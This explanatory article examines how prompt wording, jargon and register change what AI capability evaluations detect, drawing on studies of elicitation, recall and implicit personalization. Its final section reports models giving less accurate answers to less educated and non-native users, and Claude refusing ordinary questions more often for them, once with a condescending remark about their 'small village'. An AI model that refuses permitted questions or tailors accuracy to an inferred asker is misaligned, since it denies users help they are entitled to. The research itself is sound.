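# How Prompt Register and Jargon Change What AI Capability Evaluations Detect

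## What a capability evaluation measures, and what register means

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the test is usually a set of written tasks. An evaluator sends the model each task as a prompt and scores the reply against an answer key or a list of criteria. Companies run these tests before they release a model, governments use them to judge risk, and academics use them to find out whether a model is good at subjects such as medicine or law.

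An evaluator sees only a model's replies to the chosen prompts. People who know a field write about it differently from people who don't, and language models learn from the writing of both. So a question in an expert's language might bring out abilities that the same question in everyday language does not. If it does, a test in plain words could make a model look less able than it is, which matters a lot when the ability is dangerous. The direct evidence is thin and mixed, partly because "the same question" is hard to define.

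### Why a failure tells less than a success

If a model writes a working computer program, we know it can write that program, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the instructions may have been unclear, or it might have succeeded on a second try.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, borrow a way of expressing this from educational testing. Test-takers who lack a skill still get an item right at some guess rate, and those who have the skill still get the item wrong at some slip rate. With an illustrative guess rate of 5% and slip rate of 40%, a right answer multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 0.60/0.05, or 12, while a wrong answer multiplies the odds that it lacks the skill by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The right answer is much stronger evidence here because guessing is hard. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the guess rate is about 25% and the multipliers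 drop to 2.4 and 1.9, so the evaluator learns little from either result. A model may also have seen the answer in its training data and repeat it without being able to work it out.

The term *slip* covers several kinds of error. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading off the model's answer as reasons not to treat one failed item as a failed capability. It proposes looking for a pattern across many similar items instead. This works well against random slips but badly when every item shares a style of wording that the model handles poorly, because a hundred such failures are closer to one repeated failure than to a hundred independent ones.

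A model's performance is what it did in a given test, while its capability is what it can do under some feasible prompting. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability more strictly, requiring good average results over a range of questions and prompts, with little change when the wording changes slightly. By that standard, a model that solves a problem only when the prompt contains the right technical term may not have the capability. The average is probably the better guide for somebody choosing a product, but it isn't for somebody worried about misuse, since a misuser needs only one prompt that works. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. Questions about prompt wording concern the latent kind.

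### Elicitation and the cost of underestimating

Elicitation means drawing out a model's latent abilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models for serious risks, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. An evaluator can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best. The evaluator can also train the model further on similar tasks or put it inside a scaffold, a surrounding program that lets it act, look at the result and try again. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques can improve performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. That range covers elicitation in general and does not isolate the effect of vocabulary.

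The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got in a test and the score it would get with better elicitation. Nobody can measure it completely, because nobody can try every prompt and tool. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, because an outsider with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches about the model may get better performance from it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that an academic paper's claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration if the paper omits how the researchers elicited the ability. Among the full-text articles they audited on models with a switchable reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. Papers that omit such a basic setting are unlikely to explain how the researchers chose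 the wording of their prompts.

A dangerous-capability evaluation asks whether a model could give serious help in causing large-scale harm, for instance through biology or cyberattack. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lays out the usual procedure:

1. Work out how future AI systems could cause harm.
2. Identify precursor capabilities, which would appear before the dangerous ones.
3. Design proxy tasks that call on those precursors.
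4. Try to get the model to do the tasks.
5. If it ever succeeds, halt development or deployment until adequate precautions are in place.

Wording matters at the third and fourth steps and affects the outcome of the fifth. Only a success triggers a response there, so a developer who sees failures carries on. The procedure also assumes a margin of time and computing power between the first appearance of a precursor and the arrival of the full danger. If an evaluation detects the precursor late, some of that margin is already gone.

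An overestimate may lead a company to delay or restrict a harmless product needlessly, but the company can usually correct that mistake by testing again. An underestimate can lead a company to release a dangerous model without safeguards. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which anyone can then copy and run), it cannot undo the release.

Evaluators don't need to count every conceivable prompt. The sensible range depends on the threat model, which states who might misuse the model, with what skills, and to do what. A trained virologist, for example, would not type the same question as a curious teenager. AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in the expertise they need to write effective prompts and judge the answers.

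### Register, jargon and specificity

Linguists would call most of the difference between those two questions a difference in register. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including its communicative purposes. They describe a register by its situation, the words and structures common in it, and the functions that connect the two. Friends talking on the way to a restaurant say "I" and "you" a lot and ask many questions because they are addressing each other. A news reporter does both much less because they are addressing nobody in particular. A dialect belongs to a group of speakers rather than a situation, so a doctor keeps the same dialect when switching registers between a colleague and a patient.

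Registers differ mainly in how often linguistic features occur, and few have features found in no other register. They differ in grammar and everyday words as well as technical terms. Biber (2012), in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, reports that speakers in conversation dropped the word "that" from 86% of the clauses where they could have used it ("I thought you did it"), while writers of academic prose dropped it from 6%. The verb "have" also tends to take different objects, such as "dinner", "fun" or "trouble" in conversation and "an effect", "implications" or "a role" in informational writing. Researchers can measure these differences, and Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, use 67 such features to compare the writing of language models with that of people.

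Biber and Conrad note that a register can be as broad as textbooks or as narrow as graduate textbooks in sociolinguistics. "Expert register" is therefore a loose label that covers exam questions, clinical notes and research abstracts. Even a single named register varies a good deal internally, as Gracheva (2023) stresses. An experimenter who finds an effect of clinical shorthand can't assume that textbook prose has the same effect. Biber and Conrad also point out that the situation comes before the language, since people find themselves in a conversation and then begin to talk conversationally. A reader can work backwards from the language to guess the situation, and often the speaker's training, and perhaps a language model can too.

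Jargon, the technical vocabulary of a field, is one component of expert register. It is easy to confuse with lexical specificity, which is how narrow a range of things a word picks out. Replacing "xerostomia" with "dry mouth" removes jargon but still names the same condition. Replacing "amifostine", the name of one drug, with "medicine" makes the sentence easier to read, but the reader no longer knows which drug is meant. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, includes both replacements in a single example of how to simplify a question about dry mouth in thyroid cancer patients.

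### The register gap

A little notation helps to keep these things apart. Write the average score of a model as

S(m, t, w, k)

where m is the model, t the task, w the wording and k the tools and other settings. Performance is the value of S in the test that somebody actually ran. Capability on a task is the highest value that S reaches over feasible choices of w and k. "Feasible" has to exclude prompts that hand over the answer, or else every model could do everything.

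The register gap is the expert-version score minus the plain-version score, averaged over the same tasks:

G = average over t of [ S(m, t, expert, k) − S(m, t, plain, k) ]

In an invented example where a model gets 70 of 100 tasks right in expert wording and 62 right in plain wording, G is 8 percentage points. G can also be negative, since stiff or obscure prose might confuse a model as it confuses people. When G is positive, an evaluation in plain wording has an elicitation gap of at least G, and when G is negative, an evaluation in expert wording underestimates what the model can do.

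Jo and Wilson give an equation that shows what this subtraction does. They write the score on item i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the item, s(xᵢ) is the shift due to phrasing, r(h) is the shift due to settings such as the randomness of sampling, g(c) is the shift due to context such as standing instructions, and εᵢ is random error. The dots stand for other possible influences. Subtracting the result for the plain version of an item from the result for the expert version, with everything else fixed, cancels θᵢ, r and g. This leaves the difference between the two phrasing shifts, plus noise that shrinks as the number of items grows.

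An ordinary benchmark does not allow this subtraction. Jo and Wilson observe that benchmark makers choose many questions but usually phrase each one only one way, and the phrasings tend to come from the same people or the same process. Recovering ability from the scores would require the shifts caused by phrasing to average out to zero, and there is no reason to expect that when every item is written in, for instance, the prose of a medical licensing exam. Adding more items in the same prose makes the score more precise but does not remove the shift.

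θᵢ cancels only if both versions pose the same problem. If the plain version leaves out a fact needed to solve it, the model faces a different and possibly harder item, and the subtraction combines the effect of the missing fact with the effect of the wording.

### One question, two versions

Yun and colleagues studied whether the phrasing of patients' questions changes language models' answers. They took treatments and conditions from systematic reviews of clinical trials, put them into question templates, and had a small language model rewrite the terms at about a fifth-grade reading level while preserving clinical accuracy. A team that included a physician and a health communication expert then checked the results and edited many of them by hand. For example, the technical question "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment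 after surgery work for womb cancer?" in the plain version.

| Technical version | Plain version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| uterine | womb | the word only |
| adjuvant | after surgery | little beyond the word; adjuvant treatment is given in addition to the main one, here surgery |
| radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy | treatment | the kind of treatment is lost |
| carcinosarcoma | cancer | the kind of tumour is lost |

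The plain question is accurate, since carcinosarcoma of the uterus is a womb cancer and chemotherapy is a treatment, but it is much less informative. According to Cochrane's *The addition of chemotherapy and/or radiation treatment after surgery in carcinosarcoma*, the review behind the question, uterine carcinosarcomas make up 4.3% of womb cancers, and over a third have spread by diagnosis. The kind of treatment also matters. In advanced disease, women who received a combination of chemotherapy drugs had a lower risk of death than those who received a single drug, while a trial comparing whole-abdomen radiotherapy with chemotherapy found no significant difference in survival.

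The right answer is different for womb cancer in general. Cancer Research UK's *Treatment for womb cancer* explains that people with low-risk disease usually need no further treatment after surgery, whereas doctors treat carcinosarcoma like high-risk disease. So a model that answered the plain question with "it depends on the type and stage, and many people need no more treatment" would be giving good advice, but a grader with an answer key about carcinosarcoma might well mark it wrong.

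If a model scores higher on the technical version, there are three possible explanations. The words themselves might help, because "uterine carcinosarcoma" may lead the model to specialist knowledge that "womb cancer" does not, even where both would identify the same illness. The extra information might help, because the technical version names the tumour and the treatments, and any competent reader would do better with it. The wording might also affect the answer by suggesting who is asking. The technical question sounds like a clinician's and the plain one like a patient's or a worried relative's, and a model might give the patient or relative a shorter, gentler or more cautious answer while knowing just as much. Yun and colleagues chose plain language as a stand-in for low health literacy. All three could operate at once, and a single difference in score doesn't show how much each contributed.

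(In the study itself the lost detail probably did less harm than it would elsewhere, since every model also received summaries of the relevant trials, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two styles in how consistent the answers were.)

To remove the information difference, an evaluation needs an information-matched pair, two versions that differ in register but give the solver the same facts and constraints. The title of the Cochrane summary for lay readers could serve as the plain version in such a pair: "Does chemotherapy or radiation treatment after surgery work for carcinosarcoma of the womb?" It names the same treatments and tumour as the technical version, but replaces "adjuvant" with "after surgery" and "uterine" with "of the womb". It keeps "carcinosarcoma" because the tumour has no everyday name. A short explanation could replace the term, but it would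 make the plain version longer and might add facts that the technical version assumes the reader knows. Yun and colleagues had the same difficulty with "fragile X syndrome", which they dropped because they could not simplify it accurately. Matching is therefore a matter of degree, and is hardest in the fields with the densest technical vocabulary.

Even when two prompts contain exactly the same facts, their wording can still suggest different things about who is asking. In Jo and Wilson's equation, s(xᵢ) includes both the direct effect of a word and the effect of what it implies about the person typing, so separating the two takes a further experiment. The questions are whether G differs from zero once the facts are equal, how much of any difference comes from the words and how much from the apparent asker, and whether the difference is large enough, for models and tasks like those in dangerous-capability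 evaluations, that an evaluation fails to raise an alarm when it should.

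## How technical terms can bring out knowledge that plain words do not

Technical terms might help in their own right because of how language models learn. Developers train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The model predicts better if it identifies the kind of text it is continuing, since a cardiology paper and a family chat continue differently after the word "heart". A technical term like "myocardial infarction" is a strong clue because it appears mostly in textbooks, papers and hospital records, while "heart attack" appears in all kinds of text. A prompt containing "myocardial infarction" therefore makes continuations in the style of medical writing more probable, and medical writing holds most of the detailed facts about heart attacks.

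In an idealised form, the probability of an answer is a weighted average over kinds of text d:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over d of [ P(d | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, d) ]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that all text is either a medical reference or a forum post, and that the right answer follows with probability 0.8 in a reference and 0.3 in a post. The rest of the prompt makes it 40% likely that the text is a reference. If "heart attack" is equally common in both, that chance stays at 40% when the prompt uses the term, and the right answer has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. If "myocardial infarction" is 20 times as common in references, using it instead raises the chance that the text is a reference to 93%, and the probability of the right answer to about 0.77.

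Real models keep no explicit list of text types. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant probably shrinks the effect, since it rewards good answers to casually worded questions too. By the same sum, jargon can also hurt performance if the knowledge a task needs is mostly in plain texts.

That could well happen with practical knowledge. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on web text from a single register. Among the single-register models, the one trained on wikis and information sites did best on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The one trained on recipes and instructions was among the worst on MMLU but beat almost all the others on a test of physical common sense. So models do learn different things from different registers, as the account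 requires. Some of the difference must come from topic, because encyclopaedias cover more anatomy than recipes do. The experiment also varied the training text and not the test questions, so it doesn't show that a model trained on everything needs a bookish prompt to use what it learned from encyclopaedias and textbooks.

### Cueing and disambiguation

A precise term can cue the knowledge associated with it, and it can also rule out other readings of the question. In "How do you treat shock?", "shock" could mean fright, electric shock or circulatory failure. "Hypovolaemic shock" means circulatory failure from loss of blood or other fluid. A longer question can make this clear in plain words by asking how to treat someone who has lost so much blood or other fluid that their circulation is failing. If a model does as well on that question as on the technical one, its trouble with the short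 question came from the ambiguity of "shock". If it still does better with the technical term, the term is either cueing knowledge or leading the model to adapt to the sort of person who would use it.

Naming a field in a prompt can both cue a model's knowledge and clarify its task, and the two effects are easily mixed. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of language teaching, tested how many of 18 target terms GPT-4o detected in five sentences from a specialist English course. The model detected 4 with a generic prompt and 17 in the same sentences when the prompt named the discipline (food science), the topic and the expected register. The added context may have cued the vocabulary of food science, but it also told the model to attend to terminology, so the generic prompt may simply have left the task unclear. Because the test covered one model and five sentences, the result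 is best read as a demonstration that naming the field can matter a lot.

Context seems to affect models' answers less on factual questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) asked five models to pick one country from each of a series of pairs, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Across settings, the gap in average rank between richer "Global North" countries and the rest varied by 1.9 positions for subjective traits such as "better vibes", but by only 0.4 for democracy and life expectancy. Each setting changed the audience and point of view as well as the register, so register alone probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

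### Facts that a model holds but does not recall

Cueing can only help if a model holds knowledge that an ordinary question fails to bring out. Early work suggested that models mostly lacked knowledge of obscure facts, in which case rewording questions about them would do little good. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depended on how many training documents mentioned the people or things involved. It estimated that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

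Results differ for newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it in the article. It counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four short questions about it, two in each direction with different phrasings (from the band to its bassist and from the bassist to the band, for example). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but roughly a quarter to a third of them did not count as known when the models answered without reasoning first.

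Part of that difference comes from the definitions, since a fact needed only one success to count as "stored" but four to count as "known". The comparison of popular and obscure facts is more informative because it applies the same standards to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the stored facts, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. A better cue could therefore bring out a good deal of knowledge, and the opening of the original article is evidently a good cue.

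In the same study, register alone had no detectable effect. Calderon and colleagues wrote each question once in language close to the article and once in a conversational style, so that "three former members of Friends Again" became "the three guys from Friends Again". They ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two styles, with and without reasoning, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. The study covered enough facts that it would probably have detected a large effect.

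That is evidence against a general advantage for formal prose. It is weaker evidence about jargon, because both versions kept the names of the bands and people, which are probably the strongest cues in the question. In a medical question, the technical term is often a similar cue, and a plain version removes it.

### Familiar wording and rare words

Another line of work seems to favour plain words. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, found that prompts did better when the model found their wording more predictable. Their measure, perplexity, is

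perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum over i of log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

for a prompt of N tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Technical terms are rare, so one might expect them to raise perplexity and lower scores.

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) tested word frequency directly. A model rewrote school-level maths problems in more common and in rarer words, and the study kept only the rewrites that three human annotators all judged to have the same meaning. Accuracy was about 8 points higher with the more common words (71.5% against 63.6% for DeepSeek-V3, and 88.8% against 80.5% for Llama 3.3 70B). On commonsense questions the advantage was only about 2 points. So rarity alone doesn't help. But the rare words here were fancy substitutes for everyday ones, with no specialist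 literature associated with them. A term such as "carcinosarcoma" has such a literature, and the benefit of that association would have to outweigh any harm from the term's rarity.

Closeness to the training text also doesn't explain why some paraphrases do better. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compared reworded prompts with their nearest matches in a large web corpus and found no evidence that the prompts that did better had closer matches. Rare words also don't necessarily make a text unfamiliar as a whole, since textbook prose full of technical terms can be very predictable to a model trained on many textbooks.

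### One medical question in four registers

The most detailed study of register inside models is *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question with its right answer and with one wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every question-answer pair in four registers, which made 4,000 items. They then asked four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, yes or no.

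Mishra and colleagues mainly measured what could be read from a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt, rather than its yes-or-no answers. A simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to read information from these states. The researchers trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones using 400 of the questions in textbook prose only, then tested them on the other 100 questions in all four registers. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

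The same measure can score a model's output, using the probability the model gives to "yes" versus "no". The table shows both scores, averaged over the four models, with one of the study's examples.

| Register | Perplexity | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the model's own "yes" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.78 | 0.76 | asks for the "most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure" |
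| Patient | 13.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | says that the writer's father has right-sided heart failure and asks "what usually causes it?" |
| Colloquial | 51.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.63 | 0.72 | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" |

Outside the textbook register, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.095 on average, and by between 0.064 and 0.126 in individual models, with no clear trend by size. It fell further on different medical tests, by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams. Most of the signal that separates right from wrong therefore remains when the register changes.

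The average drop depends somewhat on method. The researchers took each register's result from the layer that worked best for that register. When they chose the layer using textbook items alone, the drop grew to 0.160. When a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote a smaller set of questions, the drop was 0.079. Part of the drop comes from the probe, which was trained only on textbook prose. Training it on all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 in the other three.

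The probe did worst on clinical notes, which experts write, so its results don't match the order of expertise. They follow perplexity instead, though four registers are very few to base a pattern on. In the models' own yes-or-no judgements, clinical notes came second for all four models, 1 to 3 points ahead of the patient version and 4 to 7 ahead of the colloquial version, despite having the highest perplexity. This fits the idea that technical terms help, and is probably the study's best support for it.

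The support is still modest, because the rewriting changed the answers as well as the questions, and a clinical note of a few words can't always hold everything that was in the original, though dropping the rewrites that AI judges thought unfaithful barely changed the probe's result. In the example, the main term, heart failure, appears in all four versions, sometimes as "HF", so a large change of register removed little of the jargon that mattered.

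The study also leaves open whether large models' answers change with register. It does not report how often the models answered the exam questions correctly in each register; the accuracy figures in its appendices are for the probe. The models were small, and they judged answers supplied to them, which can be much easier than producing answers. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list when they could not produce it unaided. Testing whether register changes models' answers would require varying the vocabulary and grading what the models produce.

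### Models that restate the question themselves

Cueing should matter less for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. If a user asks about womb cancer, the model can write "uterine cancer" and then "endometrial carcinoma" in its reasoning, which puts those terms in the context as if the user had typed them. The model only has to recognise the concept from a plain description, which is often easy. It cannot recover information that the plain wording left out, such as the fact that the tumour is a carcinosarcoma. If the question is ambiguous, the model can at least notice the two readings and answer both.

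There is good evidence that models can cue their own recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked models simple factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning brought out answers that the same models almost never gave without it, even though the questions left nothing to work out. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered at once, but named the right one after listing the kings in its reasoning. To test whether recalling such facts helped, the researchers extracted them from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better with this list than with meaningless filler of similar length.

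Accuracy on one set of questions also rose, from 20.6% to 26.2%, when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with filler ("Let me think." repeated to the same length), apparently because the extra tokens gave the model more computation. This makes it harder to attribute gains to restating the question. In another case, the model reached the right year after reasoning that did little more than repeat the question and plan a search, but it also did so with filler. The researchers also removed restatements of the question from their lists of facts, so the experiment shows that related facts can serve as cues but does not test whether a technical paraphrase can.

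Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, it cut the gap between popular and obscure facts from 21.4 points to 12.5. If plain wording makes recall harder in the same way obscurity does, reasoning should also narrow the gap between plain and technical prompts. It might not close that gap completely, because even with reasoning the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

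Cues that a model generates for itself can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's reasoning against web searches. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A model that turns a plain description into the wrong technical term could presumably go wrong in the same way.

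Models don't always retrieve what they know as well as they could, either. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding an instruction to think step by step raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions, but did not help with mathematics. Further training on recalling facts improved recall more. The training that makes a model good at mathematics evidently doesn't fully teach it to retrieve what it knows, so an evaluator can't assume that a reasoning model will find the expert's term whenever that term would help.

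## How a model adjusts its answer to the person it infers is asking

A model that has found the expert term may still leave it out of its answer, since someone who asks about a "heart attack" may not want to read about "myocardial infarction". *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) calls it implicit personalization when a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its answer to fit. The model may change the answer's depth, vocabulary and caution, and sometimes the answer itself.

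The weighted average given earlier for kinds of text works just as well for kinds of asker, a:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over a of [ P(a | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, a) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model includes some detail 90% of the time when an expert asks and 40% of the time when a layperson asks. If plain wording makes it 20% likely that the asker is an expert, the detail appears with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. If technical wording raises that chance to 70%, the probability is 0.75. This rise is about the same as in the example about kinds of text, but here the model can recall the detail every time and leaves it out for most laypeople. An evaluator can often distinguish the two cases by asking for the detail in a follow-up question.

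### What a model can tell about the asker

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students research topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot and rate their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 then estimated those ratings from the text of the questions, with ten rated questions from the same student as examples. Its estimates were off by 0.49 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison because the students called themselves novices on just over half of the 1,270 questions, so always answering "novice" would have been off by about 0.95.

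The text was still clearly informative. The useful cues were which technical terms the student used and how. Somebody who asks what a term means is probably new to it, while somebody who uses it to ask about something else probably isn't. Adding data on how fluently the student typed cut the error to 0.40, but a model that receives only the finished text doesn't have that data.

A model is much worse at inferring a person's expertise from a single question with no history. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o questions from two exam-style test sets and had it place the asker at one of five levels or answer "unknown". They ran each question five times. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 28% of the time on one set and 83% on the other. Agreement between runs was only 0.41 and 0.31, respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cao and Huang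 point out that anybody can paste a question full of jargon from the web.

Exam questions are a hard test of whether a model can infer who is asking, because students, teachers and examiners all use the same wording. Many capability evaluations also use exam questions, so their prompts may contain few clues about the asker. Even if a model's guess about the asker's expertise is unstable, its answers may still change, because it can respond to a cue without being able to name a level of expertise. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that models infer users' demographic groups from stereotyped cues, and that these inferences affect both their internal states and their answers. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity. Steering the internal states towards the stated identity reduced the effect, which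 suggests that these states help to shape the answers. The study concerned demographics, and models may respond differently to cues about expertise.

### Simpler answers and worse answers

Suppose somebody asks why a heart attack damages the heart. One model might answer that a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of oxygen, which is correct and suits a layperson. Another might answer that high blood pressure bursts the heart, which is wrong whoever is asking. A cardiologist's answer key might require a mention of a ruptured fatty plaque and a clot, which the first answer leaves out. A grader using that key would fail both answers, although only the second shows any lack of knowledge.

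*Who's Asking?* (2025), which tests whether users' descriptions of themselves affect factual answers, makes the same distinction. Under its standard, a model may adapt the phrasing or complexity of an answer to the user, but the factual content should stay the same. Multiple-choice questions make this easier to check because they leave no room for simplification, so a model that picks a different option for a different asker has changed more than its style.

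*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), the largest recent study of prompt wording, looks at open-ended writing. It took requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and used a model to translate them into English of varying fluency. It set the levels of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling separately, each from 1 to 4. One of the weakest versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while a fluent one speaks of introducing "Chinese cuisine".

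Zhou and colleagues tested three models for similarities between prompts and answers. Prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary got answers that were better in the same respects, but spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over. These results are consistent with a model writing for the person it infers is asking, but also with a model continuing in the style of the prompt without inferring anything about the asker.

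The study measured "correctness" by having another language model rate the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Across 34 open-weight models, a one-level increase in a prompt characteristic was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21. The tasks included emails, summaries and stories, so the ratings don't measure whether answers were right or wrong, and the rating model may give higher scores to polished or technical-sounding prose.

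Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. The instructions for low content asked for vague and undeveloped ideas, so missing information probably explains part of the content effect. Replacing jargon is closer to changing vocabulary, which had a small effect. That effect may well be real, since richer vocabulary was still associated with better answers in a separate comparison of prompts with similar meaning. But these results fall far short of showing that a model can solve a problem in one wording and not in another.

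### Medical advice and the patient's tone

Advice to patients is a better test of substance, because it is clear whether a recommendation to see a doctor has changed. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They made the tone anxious or "colourful" (more dramatic and colloquial), changed or removed the patient's gender, and added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks or capitals. Four models then answered the original and altered messages, and the researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinic, or to have a test or referral.

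Altering the message changed the advice about managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. The colourful tone had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, and wrongly moved patients towards looking after themselves 5.9 points more often than rerunning the original did. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because errors in the other direction became less common.

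Not all of the change in advice comes from the model's judgement about the patient. Writing the message in capitals changed the advice by 5.4 points and adding spaces by 6.4, though neither reveals much about the patient's education, so perhaps half of the colourful tone's effect is ordinary instability. A second test, in which models diagnosed 1,333 written cases, also suggests instability. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, with similar drops for typos, capitals, spaces and changes of gender. The researchers did not try the anxious or colourful tone in this test because clinicians had written the cases. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as general brittleness and do not expect a given change to push a model reliably in one direction.

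The follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It compared five models with ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly above the individual physicians' 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9, while no change lowered MedGemma-27B's by more than 3.6. The first study mostly found that altered wording led models to recommend less care. In the second, the models already recommended too much care on the original cases, and altered wording often increased the excess.

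Because a more dramatic message might describe a sicker patient, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewriting. Averaged over two gender changes and two tone changes, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14. The physicians' results barely changed, but selecting cases where their majority view held nearly guarantees that. The losses are still hard to explain as sensible responses to new medical facts, at least for Qwen and DeepSeek.

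These experiments show that tone can change a model's decision as well as its phrasing. They don't compare plain with expert wording, since every message came from a patient. None of the models was among the strongest available by the time the second study appeared.

### Users who describe themselves as less educated

An experimenter can change only the model's impression of the asker by adding a description of the person to an otherwise unchanged question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put short biographies before 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, then compared the answers with the models' answers when there was no biography.

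On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English, with the largest drop for users in both groups. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, but GPT-4's was too small to be statistically significant. The questions stayed the same, so the change of user lowered accuracy. A model that gives people the answers they seem likely to believe would produce this pattern, because people often get the misconception questions wrong.

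Wording can also affect whether a safety-trained model declines to answer, so evaluators should not count a refusal as inability. On these ordinary questions, Claude declined almost 11% of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no similar increase. In one reply, Claude told the user that the question "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered some of the same questions correctly for other users. Because Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated accuracy over all the questions, including those Claude declined, the extra refusals could account for up to 7 points of its drop in accuracy.

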